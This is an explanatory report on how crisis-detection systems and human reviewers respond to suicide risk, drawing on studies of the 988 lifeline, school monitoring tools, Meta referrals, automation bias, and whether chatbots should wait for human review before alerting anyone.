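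There is some evidence that the 988 Lifeline saves lives. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study that compared suicide deaths after the launch with the number projected from earlier trends. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide, against an expected 39,901. England, which made no similar change to its crisis lines, had no comparable drop.

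The comparison between states is less convincing. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, by 146%, youth suicides were 18.2% below the projection. In the ten where calls grew least, by 24%, they were 10.6% below it. If extra calls explained the whole drop, the second group's drop should have been much smaller. Something else probably helped too, and the researchers caution that they can't establish the cause.

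Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) reports that 88% of the 437 lifeline users in a federal survey of adults said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey couldn't include anyone who died, and people with bad experiences may have been less willing to take part. The centers have little information about what happens to people afterwards.

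### School monitoring at night

Schools have tried to reach children who haven't asked for help. Gaggle, one of the main companies that monitor students for schools, scans what about six million American students write on school devices and accounts, day and night. According to *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, the software sends a screenshot of a possible problem to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think it might be serious, the company alerts the school, by phone when the danger looks imminent. In rare cases when nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student.

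Gaggle can have a reviewer awake at 2 a.m., but the person who has to act is often a school employee in bed with a phone nearby. Gaggle didn't put its screenshots behind a password, so that staff could open them quickly. That left almost 3,500 unredacted student documents open to reporters who were accidentally given links to them after requesting records from the school district in Vancouver, Washington. Gaggle has since limited access without a login to 72 hours.

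Other companies leave even more to the school. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (2025), O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, but only six mentioned human reviewers and only two offered crisis response by their own staff. In Baltimore, police responded to the alerts when school staff were unavailable, according to WHYY.

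The arrangement can get someone treated even when the alert comes too late to prevent an overdose. NextDraft's *Talking Out of School* quotes a New York Times account of a girl named Madi, who texted a friend at night, while her family was asleep, that she planned to overdose. The alert reached her school's head counselor, who passed it to the police. Madi had already taken about 15 pills when an officer got to her, and she went straight to hospital.

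Most alerts are not like this. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), a separate Associated Press investigation, analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle sent to schools in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. If Gaggle's human reviewers screened these incidents as the company describes, they let the false alarms through.

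A rate of one real alert in three may be good enough, depending on how the school responds. By the earlier inequality for the ladder of responses, acting is worthwhile if it does more than twice as much good in a real case as harm in a false one. A chat with a counselor easily meets that condition. One counselor in Vancouver welcomed false alarms as a chance to meet students she didn't know.

Police involvement is much harder to justify. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke to her friends, and officers arrested her for it the same morning. Her mother says that they strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A slower response would have been better for her. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye doesn't report how many of those children were in real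 danger.

Some schools also receive far more alerts than anyone could read. The New Franklin district in Missouri has about 400 students, and its free version of a program called Bark has produced hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is at least 500 per student. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one more counselor. One counselor could help only a small share of the district's roughly 22,000 students, but alerts won't help much either if nobody has time to follow them up.

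### Does monitoring reduce self-harm?

When Bryan and Lurye published their investigation, no independent study had shown that it does. They cite a 2023 report by RAND, a research institute, which found "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint about one of Gaggle's competitors, reports the most favourable result. It compared 65 counties where schools made sustained use of Beacon, a tool for detecting suicide risk, with 1,236 other counties. The two groups had similar youth suicide rates before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon. GoGuardian (2025) now cites a 26% difference in its marketing.

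A reduction of a quarter would be remarkable for software that sees only what students do on school accounts and devices. It is more than twice the drop linked to 988. Districts that buy such tools may also have more counselors, or may have recovered differently from the pandemic. The preprint adjusts for demographic and regional differences but acknowledges that it provides little evidence about cause. The result justifies a better study, perhaps one that introduces the software in randomly chosen schools first.

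The companies' own counts of rescues are weaker evidence. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* says the company helped save 1,088 lives in the 2024–25 school year and made 26,855 emergency phone calls, or about one life for every 25 calls. *Beyond the Classroom*, an article in a Northwestern University law journal, calls such figures self-reported and unverifiable. To count a life saved, Gaggle would have to know what the student would have done without the alert. The article also relays criticism that Gaggle expects its contract reviewers to get through hundreds of incidents an hour, which even at 200 an hour would leave 18 seconds for each.

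Monitoring may also stop students from writing the things it is meant to detect. One Oklahoma teenager stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Schools in Durham, North Carolina, dropped Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. But a pupil near Seattle who may have been a trafficking victim used the system much like a crisis line, typing messages so that a member of staff would read them.

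### Facebook's emergency referrals

Facebook has used software to look for suicidal posts since 2017. The company said at the time that its engineers had trained a classifier on posts reported by friends and relatives and on reviewers' decisions about those posts. A trained reviewer reads each flagged post. The user may then see helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend. In serious cases, Facebook may ask local authorities to visit the person to see whether they are safe (a wellness check).

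The number of cases Facebook reports sending to emergency responders has grown a great deal. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) reported more than 100 wellness checks in a month, and Facebook (2018) put the total at over 1,000 about a year after the work began. In 2025 the company, by then called Meta, made more than 19,000 emergency referrals worldwide, or about 52 a day, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). The earlier totals covered only cases the software had found, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

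Little is known about what happened on those visits. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) reports that Facebook refused to say how accurate the system was or how many of 3,500 wellness checks had been real emergencies. Eight years later, Meta's announcement gives the number of referrals but no response times or outcomes. The company may not know the outcomes, since police have little reason to report back, but it could ask them, as 988's centers must when they send emergency services.

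Meta is building a way to alert emergency services about conversations with its chatbot. It has started by alerting teenagers' parents, and a person reads every flagged chat before an alert goes out. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, the reviewer is supposed to alert the parent anyway. That rule should speed up the decision, because the reviewer doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity first.

### What makes a response fast

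The fast services all have people on duty whose main job is to answer. Many school systems don't, since a district can buy round-the-clock detection for much less than it costs to staff a desk at night. Responders at the fast services also have a narrower task. Cerebral's specialists only had to decide whether a message deserved further attention, whereas OpenAI's investigators had to judge whether a threat was credible and imminent and whether to tell the police.

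Consent saves even more time, because a 988 counselor can talk to a caller without first establishing that the danger is real. A false alarm leads only to a conversation, so crisis lines have no equivalent of the review that OpenAI hopes to finish within an hour.

Responders can find someone more easily when they already know who the person is. Cerebral's specialists could open a patient's record from the alert, and a school can usually look up a student's address. Crisis lines have less information. Since September 2024, 988 has used callers' approximate location to choose a local center, but in March 2026 it still routed texts by area code, so someone who had moved across the country could reach a counselor in the wrong state. The big phone companies have until April 2027 to provide location data for texts.

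A chatbot company can get some of these advantages in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Contact gives the company consent and a relationship to draw on, but only for users who set it up before the crisis. For everyone else, the quickest route to a trained person is probably a direct connection to a line that already has counselors waiting.

That would work only if 988 could handle the extra contacts. The line now receives close to 700,000 contacts a month, or about 160,000 a week. If 15% of the 1.8 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning each week live in the United States, and one in four of them accepted a transfer, 988 would receive another 67,500 contacts a week, an increase of about 40%. In a survey published in May 2026, 71% of the line's center leaders already said they were understaffed. Unless the company also paid for more counselors, its users could lengthen the wait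 for everyone who contacts 988.

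## Do reviewers judge for themselves or approve what the machine says?

Cerebral's crisis specialists rejected about a third of the flags they read, so they did not approve everything. Most companies publish too little for outsiders to check even this. But psychologists and economists have run many experiments on how people use advice from machines, and they find that people sometimes follow bad advice and sometimes reject good advice.

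Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a reviewer alerts a parent because the software scored a song lyric as a suicide threat. An omission error is missing something because the machine gave no warning. If the specialist in Dana's case had read only the flagged message from 11:40, nobody would have noticed the one from 11:10. Reviewers can catch such omissions by reading the messages around a flagged one, but only in conversations that reach them.

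### Students and pilots in a simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or they passed a marked point. Half of them also had a computer monitor that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew the monitor made mistakes and the gauges never did. Of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

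The students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The students with the monitor also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although their gauges showed that the instructions were wrong. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, adds that only one of these students resisted all six wrong instructions and that 23% followed all six.

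These students underestimated the machine's accuracy. They guessed that its announcements and instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can apparently underrate a machine and still follow its instructions, perhaps because checking takes effort and they have other things to do. A company that asks its reviewers whether they trust the classifier will therefore learn little about whether they check its output.

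The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for the others. They did much better on the 88 events that the monitor handled properly (83.0 correct responses against 71.9) and much worse on the remaining 12 (5.6 against 11.8). At those rates, the monitor would stop being useful if it failed on about one event in five. Crisis flags often have a higher error rate than that, but reviewers would probably start dismissing the flags if the machine was usually wrong, rather than keep following it.

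Professional pilots made similar mistakes. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. Afterwards the pilots said the message alone would not have been enough evidence. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming signs that were not there. If reviewers do the same, their written reasons may list evidence they never saw, and an auditor who reads only those reasons could conclude they had checked carefully.

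Some obvious remedies did little. Pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to create that feeling had no significant effect. Skitka also tested two-person crews, who made omission and commission errors as often as people working alone. A second reviewer who starts from the same flag may therefore add less protection than a company expects, unless that person reads something the first one didn't. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and Alberdi (2009) argues that training doesn't address all the causes of what looks like over-reliance.

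### Fact-checkers, teachers and recruiters

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned money for correct answers. They got 73.5% right, while the AI alone would have got 73.3%.

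The two figures are close only because participants did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, clearly improving on the AI. When the AI put it below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. They gave their own impressions too much weight, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

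Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. A crisis reviewer could similarly skim a conversation because its score is high, and then trust that hasty impression over the score.

About 2,000 other people then tested different ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Share of statements judged correctly |
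|---|---|
| People decide every case without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest without seeing the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest and see the estimate | 74.9% |

Showing people the machine's estimate helped when they had to decide every case. When they received only the uncertain cases, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A company that sends only uncertain cases to reviewers might therefore hide the estimate with almost no loss of accuracy, and it would get a more independent opinion.

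The AI in this experiment was GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best arrangement would still give people some of the statements, though far fewer, and would barely improve on the AI alone. This may not hold for crisis cases, because a model can't look up whether a teenager is in danger the way it can look up whether a Wikipedia statement is true.

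Experts can miss errors that are easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

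When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points from it if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, that distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. With the AI label, the average error was only about half that. Most of that error was not specific to AI, because a colleague's wrong mark was nearly as persuasive. A specialist who sees a first reviewer's verdict before reading a case could be swayed in the same way.

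The teachers were more likely to let a harsh mark stand if they thought the grader was competent. If reviewers also take severity as a sign of competence, they will accept a high risk score more readily than a low one. That would help Dana but harm someone who gets a police visit because of a false alarm. Marking homework is very different from crisis review, however. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the researchers are developing training to show teachers how their judgment is likely to go wrong, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes is not enough.

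Some errors can be seen only across many cases. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen job applicants with simulated AI recommendations. For each job, participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. The jobs ranged from systems analyst to housekeeper, and participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often without AI or with neutral AI, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

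Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants could follow the AI on any one job without making a bad choice, and the bias appeared only across many choices. Similarly, if a crisis classifier overrates the risk in one group's slang, each flag may look reasonable to the reviewer, and someone would have to compare hundreds of decisions to notice the problem. Participants who first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias were 13% less biased, so preparation may help a little.

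Explaining the software's flags, for instance by highlighting the phrase that triggered them, could make reviewers less accurate when most flags are wrong. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues tested explanations on 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects carried over to reviewers, explanations would help on balance only when the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. In a queue where 8% of flags are correct, they would lower reviewers' accuracy by almost four points.

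### When people overrule the machine

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, its call workers have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide whether to send an investigator. A program calculates the score from county records, including earlier welfare cases and criminal histories. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory" label, and a worker who wants to close one without an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

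A technical fault gave the program some wrong data, so some of the scores workers saw were too high and others too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had decided. They left out calls that the law requires the county to investigate, such as those about sexual abuse.

The workers investigated 66% of cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode 43% of the wrong labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. This shows that they did not simply accept the label, but it is weaker evidence of good judgment, because the two rates are only nine points apart. A "wrong" label also means only that the program would have given a lower score with the right data, so some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway.

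The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Even when the program's score for the risk that a child would need to leave home was more than 12 points too low, workers were about as likely to investigate a high-risk case as if the high-risk label had appeared.

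They also took the program into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the high-scoring calls. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons the workers did well. The workers had the information from the call and could look up the correct county records, so they weren't relying on the score to understand the family. They had also learned the job before the program existed. A chatbot company can meet the first condition by giving reviewers the whole conversation and time to read it. Experience without a score is harder to provide, because many reviewers will have worked with flags since their first day, but new staff could practise on old conversations with no score attached.

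Other professionals rely too little on machines. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested radiologists and found that AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Background information about the patient did improve performance. For a crisis reviewer, a user's earlier conversations might similarly help more than a better risk score.

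Psychologists call the tendency to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found it when people predict what others will do, and automation bias when people diagnose a present problem. Crisis reviewers make both kinds of judgment. Deciding whether Dana's message describes a plan is mainly a diagnosis, whereas OpenAI's staff had to predict whether Jesse Van Rootselaar would attack somebody.

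The type of participant also seems to matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the tasks. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Some studies of experts doing their real tasks did find bias, but much less.

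Experiments on students and crowd workers therefore probably overstate how often a committed professional rubber-stamps. But a contract moderator with a daily quota has the same incentive as a crowd worker to finish quickly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, also concludes that experts as well as novices become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

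### Few experiments on moderators

Researchers have run few experiments of this kind on professional content moderators. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions and their judgments came to match the AI's closely. It also cites evidence that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgment. Neither finding shows how often a crisis reviewer would approve a wrong flag.

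More is known about how moderators differ from one another. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that moderators on the same team disagree at "modest, but concerning rates". They built a system that learns from past decisions which cases are likely to divide a team and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases felt more confident about the difficult ones. This doesn't prove they were right more often, but a team with limited capacity could use the system's approach to get second opinions on the cases where they are most likely to change the decision.

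A proper test of crisis reviewers would need working reviewers, realistic conversations and a reliable judgment of which users were in danger. The companies already have the reviewers and the conversations, so they could run the test much more easily than a university could.

### Rare cases and long shifts

People often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect when people check mammograms and baggage scans or look for road hazards. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that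 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

In the example from Dana's night, only about 8% of the flags that reached reviewers were real. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people in the laboratory can miss 40% of targets or more when targets are this rare. If reviewers missed 30% of the 900 real cases flagged that night instead of 7%, they would dismiss 270 people in danger instead of 63. The actual loss could be much smaller, because reading a conversation is different from searching a picture and a blunt statement is hard to overlook. Reviewers seem more likely to miss a veiled message.

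People searching for something rare often miss it because they tend to give up sooner. They also get used to pressing the "nothing here" button and sometimes press it too fast. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) shows that many of these misses disappear when people can correct their previous answer, so an undo button could be a simple improvement. Another cause is mind wandering, according to a recent experiment with 60 people by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

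Attention also fades with time. The psychologist Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people who watched a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Crisis reviewers have a more active task, but they can still go a long time without seeing a real case. At 8% precision, the chance that 20 flags in a row are all false is nearly one in five, and at ten minutes a case, reviewing those 20 flags takes more than three hours.

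A run of false flags can cause alert fatigue, in which reviewers stop taking flags seriously and dismiss them without reading them properly. This is also a failure of independent judgment, although the reviewers' repeated disagreement with the machine looks like independence in the statistics.

Quotas make both habits more likely. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on a machine, and a moderator who spends less than 30 seconds on a post has almost no time to look beyond the flag. The software's design may determine which way a hurried reviewer errs. People will tend to dismiss flags if approving one requires a written explanation and dismissing it takes one click, and to approve them if an override needs a manager's signature, as in Allegheny County.

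Several sensible remedies have failed in the laboratory. People still missed rare targets when researchers made them wait before answering, filmed them, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Adding a second searcher helped in some experiments but not in others. A ten-second wait before reviewers can click "dismiss" may therefore slow the queue without helping them catch more.

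### What the work does to reviewers

The work can also make reviewers ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In 2024 a Kenyan psychiatrist, reporting for a lawsuit against Meta and its contractor, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. The diagnoses show that the harm can be severe and affect many people in one workplace, but because these moderators were involved in legal claims, the number can't be used to estimate how common the illness is among moderators generally.

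This alone justifies protecting reviewers, but it probably also affects the people they are trying to help. A reviewer who dreads the next file has a reason to look at it as briefly as possible. If experienced staff leave, the company loses the people best able to tell when the software is wrong.

One way to reduce the harm is to soften what reviewers see. *HateBuffer* (2025) presents a system that modifies hate speech before a moderator reads it. That may work for insults, which often keep their meaning in milder wording. It is riskier in a crisis, because the exact words may show whether someone is quoting a song or describing a plan. A reviewer who reads a software paraphrase would again depend on a machine's interpretation.

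Companies can also limit the hours anyone spends on disturbing cases, but this requires more staff. The crisis team described earlier needed about 62 employees, each reviewing for 30 hours a week. With a limit of 20 hours, it would need about 92. The extra 30 employees would not shorten the queue, so a company that judges its team by cases per employee will be tempted to do without them.

### How to detect rubber-stamping

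Suppose 90% of a company's flags are right. A reviewer who approves every flag without reading it agrees with the software 100% of the time and is right 90% of the time. Another reviewer reads each case independently and is also right 90% of the time. This person agrees with the software when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

or 82% of cases. Both reviewers have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can't tell them apart.

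Planted flags can. The company inserts some cases that it knows to be false alarms and counts how many the reviewer rejects.

| Reviewer | Agrees with the software | Is right overall | Rejects planted false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Approves half without reading, judges the rest with 90% accuracy | 91% | 90% | 45% |
| Judges every case with 90% accuracy | 82% | 90% | 90% |
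| Is always right | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Agreement with the software is a poor guide too. The reviewer who skips half the cases agrees with it 91% of the time, almost as often as the one who never makes a mistake. Overall accuracy would distinguish the two, but companies seldom learn what really happened to the person in each case. They do know the right answer for cases planted as tests.

A small number of planted cases is enough to detect serious rubber-stamping. Out of 20 planted false alarms, the careful reviewer with 90% accuracy would reject 18 on average, and the one who skips half would reject nine. If passing requires rejecting at least 15, the careful reviewer would fail about 1% of the time, and the other would pass less than 1% of the time.

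The company needs to plant real emergencies as well as false alarms, because a reviewer who dismisses everything would correctly reject every false alarm. This matters most in a crisis queue, where most flags are false. Suppose only 8% are real, and a careful reviewer approves 90% of the real emergencies and 10% of the false alarms. That reviewer is right 90% of the time, while someone who dismisses every case is right 92% of the time, so a manager who rewards accuracy would favor the reviewer who dismisses everything. The company therefore needs to compare how often each reviewer approves the two kinds of planted case, since a reviewer who approves both at the same rate isn't telling them apart.

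Airports already do something similar. Many countries require a system that projects pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results are too low must take more training.

Planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 images, a tenth of which contained one. In one condition, about half the students also saw 50 planted images scattered among the others. Every planted image contained a T and came with feedback. These students found more of the real targets and raised few false alarms. The earlier experiments summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*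 achieved a similar gain with bursts of frequent targets, but false alarms also rose.

The benefit depends on the planted targets resembling the real ones. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues had people look for both a T and an O, and detection of each letter improved more when that letter appeared more often among the planted cases. If a crisis service plants only blunt statements of intent, its reviewers may get better at noticing those but not at noticing someone who says everyone would be better off without them.

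Planted cases also take up capacity. At the experiment's ratio of one planted case for every five real flags, the crisis team of eleven would receive 72 cases an hour instead of 60 and fall steadily behind. With no added staff, even three planted cases an hour would make people in danger wait longer, raising the mean wait from seven minutes to about 17. A twelfth reviewer would bring it down to less than four.

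Reviewers must also be unable to recognise planted cases, or they will be careful only with those. Invented conversations may sound scripted, so old cases that the company has since resolved, with names and other identifying details changed, would be more convincing. The system must block any alert or police referral that a reviewer orders for a planted case, without revealing beforehand that the case is a test.

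A company can use closed cases to test how much the score influences reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately showing call workers wrong scores in real cases would be unethical, and they could study the effect only because a fault had already produced wrong scores. On closed cases, the company can safely show one group of reviewers a high score and another group a low score for the same conversation. If 80% of those who see the high score would send an alert and only 40% of those who see the low one would, the score has a large effect on the decision. The company could also give a third group no score to learn what reviewers conclude from the conversation alone.

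Comparing reviewers with each other can also show whether they defer to the software. If two people who read the same cases separately agree 82% of the time, but each agrees with the software 98% of the time when its score is visible, they are probably deferring to it. The second-worker check at the contractor's site in Arizona can't detect deference if both workers see the same flag and follow it.

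Logs of what reviewers opened take even less work to collect, though they give less information. A reviewer who decides twenty seconds after opening a conversation of several hundred messages can't have read all of it. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have been answering email. The company would learn more by recording whether the reviewer opened the earlier part of the conversation before deciding. In Dana's case, a specialist who never scrolled back to 11:10 might still have made the right decision, but would have based it only on the one message the software picked out.

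## Should a system wait for a human before it acts?

Training and testing reviewers can improve their decisions, but a review still takes several minutes, and some people in danger don't have that long. Companies, crisis services and bereaved families have given four answers to the question of what a system should do during the review.

### The four positions

Several organisations want a person to approve any step that involves somebody other than the user. OpenAI's reviewers read a case before the company alerts a parent or a Trusted Contact, and Meta's do the same before a parent alert. Under the 988 policy, a supervisor should ideally agree before a counselor sends emergency services. The main argument for this is that nobody can undo these steps. A mother who receives a false alarm will remember it even if the company apologises. A reviewer can often prevent such a mistake by seeing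 within a couple of minutes that an alarming sentence came from a song.

Privacy can also favour this position. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes a plan to encrypt chats so that nobody but the user, not even OpenAI, can read them. Software would do all the detection, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team. Those reviewers could still stop false alarms, but they could hardly search for cases the software had missed.

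Others want the system to alert someone automatically. Adam Raine's parents asked the court to make OpenAI notify parents whenever a child expresses suicidal thoughts, which would leave little room for a reviewer's discretion. Of the 14 school-monitoring companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined, eight didn't mention human reviewers, so some of them presumably send alerts straight from the software. The case for automatic alerts is strongest when there is little time to act, because a parent at home can find out within a minute what a reviewer may never learn from a transcript. When OpenAI launched parent alerts, it said that a needless alarm was better than silence, but it kept its human reviewers.

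A third view is that the system should help the user within the conversation and tell nobody else. Anthropic's banner in Claude works this way, and so did OpenAI's handling of self-harm in August 2025. This help reaches people within seconds, including those with no parent or friend who could safely receive an alert. It also gives users no reason to hide what they feel.

It also depends on how well the chatbot responds. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. With these and other updates, safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests where the signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates,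 so 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a wrong note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later chats. Progress also may not last, since ChatGPT named hotlines less often in the second round of Common Sense Media's tests.

The remaining option is to take a mild, reversible step immediately while a person reviews anything stronger. Trusted Contact works this way. ChatGPT immediately tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI's age checks also follow this pattern. Constantin reports that the company moves users into the teen version when their behaviour suggests they are under 18, and that adults moved by mistake can leave it by proving their age.

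A mild step can also produce information. If ChatGPT asks Dana directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, her answer may help her, and it gives the reviewer much more information than one ambiguous sentence. In Common Sense Media's latest tests, ChatGPT rarely asked any questions.

### A worked comparison

Suppose the harm is real in a share *p* of flagged cases. Timely action is worth *B* in a real case, and a false alarm costs *C*. Acting at once is then worth

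*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

per flag. If the company waits, three more numbers matter: the share of windows still open after the review (*w*), the share of real cases that reviewers approve (*s*), and the share of false alarms that they approve by mistake (*f*). Waiting is worth

*pwsB* − (1 − *p*)*fC*.

Suppose the probability *p* that a case is real is 0.1, and the benefit *B* of acting on a real case in time is 100. Suppose also that 40% of windows for action are still open after review, and that reviewers approve 80% of real cases and 10% of false ones. If acting on a false alarm does 5 units of harm, acting at once is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and waiting is worth 3.2 − 0.45 = 2.75. If it does 20 units of harm, acting at once is worth 10 − 18 = −8, and waiting is worth 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4.

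The other two positions require two more invented numbers. Suppose that immediately offering a counselor resolves 15% of real cases, and that making the offer to someone who isn't in danger carries a penalty of 0.5.

| Policy | False alarm costs 5 | False alarm costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert someone at once | 5.5 | −8 |
| Alert someone only after review | 2.75 | 1.4 |
| Offer a counselor and do nothing else | 1.05 | 1.05 |
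| Offer a counselor at once, and alert someone after review | 3.3 | 2.0 |

An immediate alert is better than a reviewed one as long as the harm from a false alarm is below about 8.4. The harm from mistakenly texting a supportive parent may well be below that, while the harm from a mistaken police visit is almost certainly above it. The combined policy is better than waiting in both cases, but it isn't always the best choice, because when false alarms do little enough harm, holding back the alert does more harm than sending it.

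Speed matters more than accuracy in this example. Perfectly accurate reviewers who took just as long would raise the value of waiting only to 4.0, because 60% of the windows for acting would still close before they decided. If ordinary reviewers could decide instantly, waiting would be worth 7.55 when false alarms do little harm and 6.2 when they do a lot.

A better detector strengthens the case for acting at once. If a false alarm is weighted at 20, alerting immediately is better once about 21% of flags are real. A specialist mental health app could easily reach that level, but a general-purpose chatbot would probably need a higher threshold for flagging, and so would miss more people.

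### What the numbers leave out

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, and *w* is especially uncertain. It is also an average over cases with very different deadlines. If the most dangerous cases have the shortest windows, the 40% that stay open will include few of them, and the formula will overstate the benefit of waiting.

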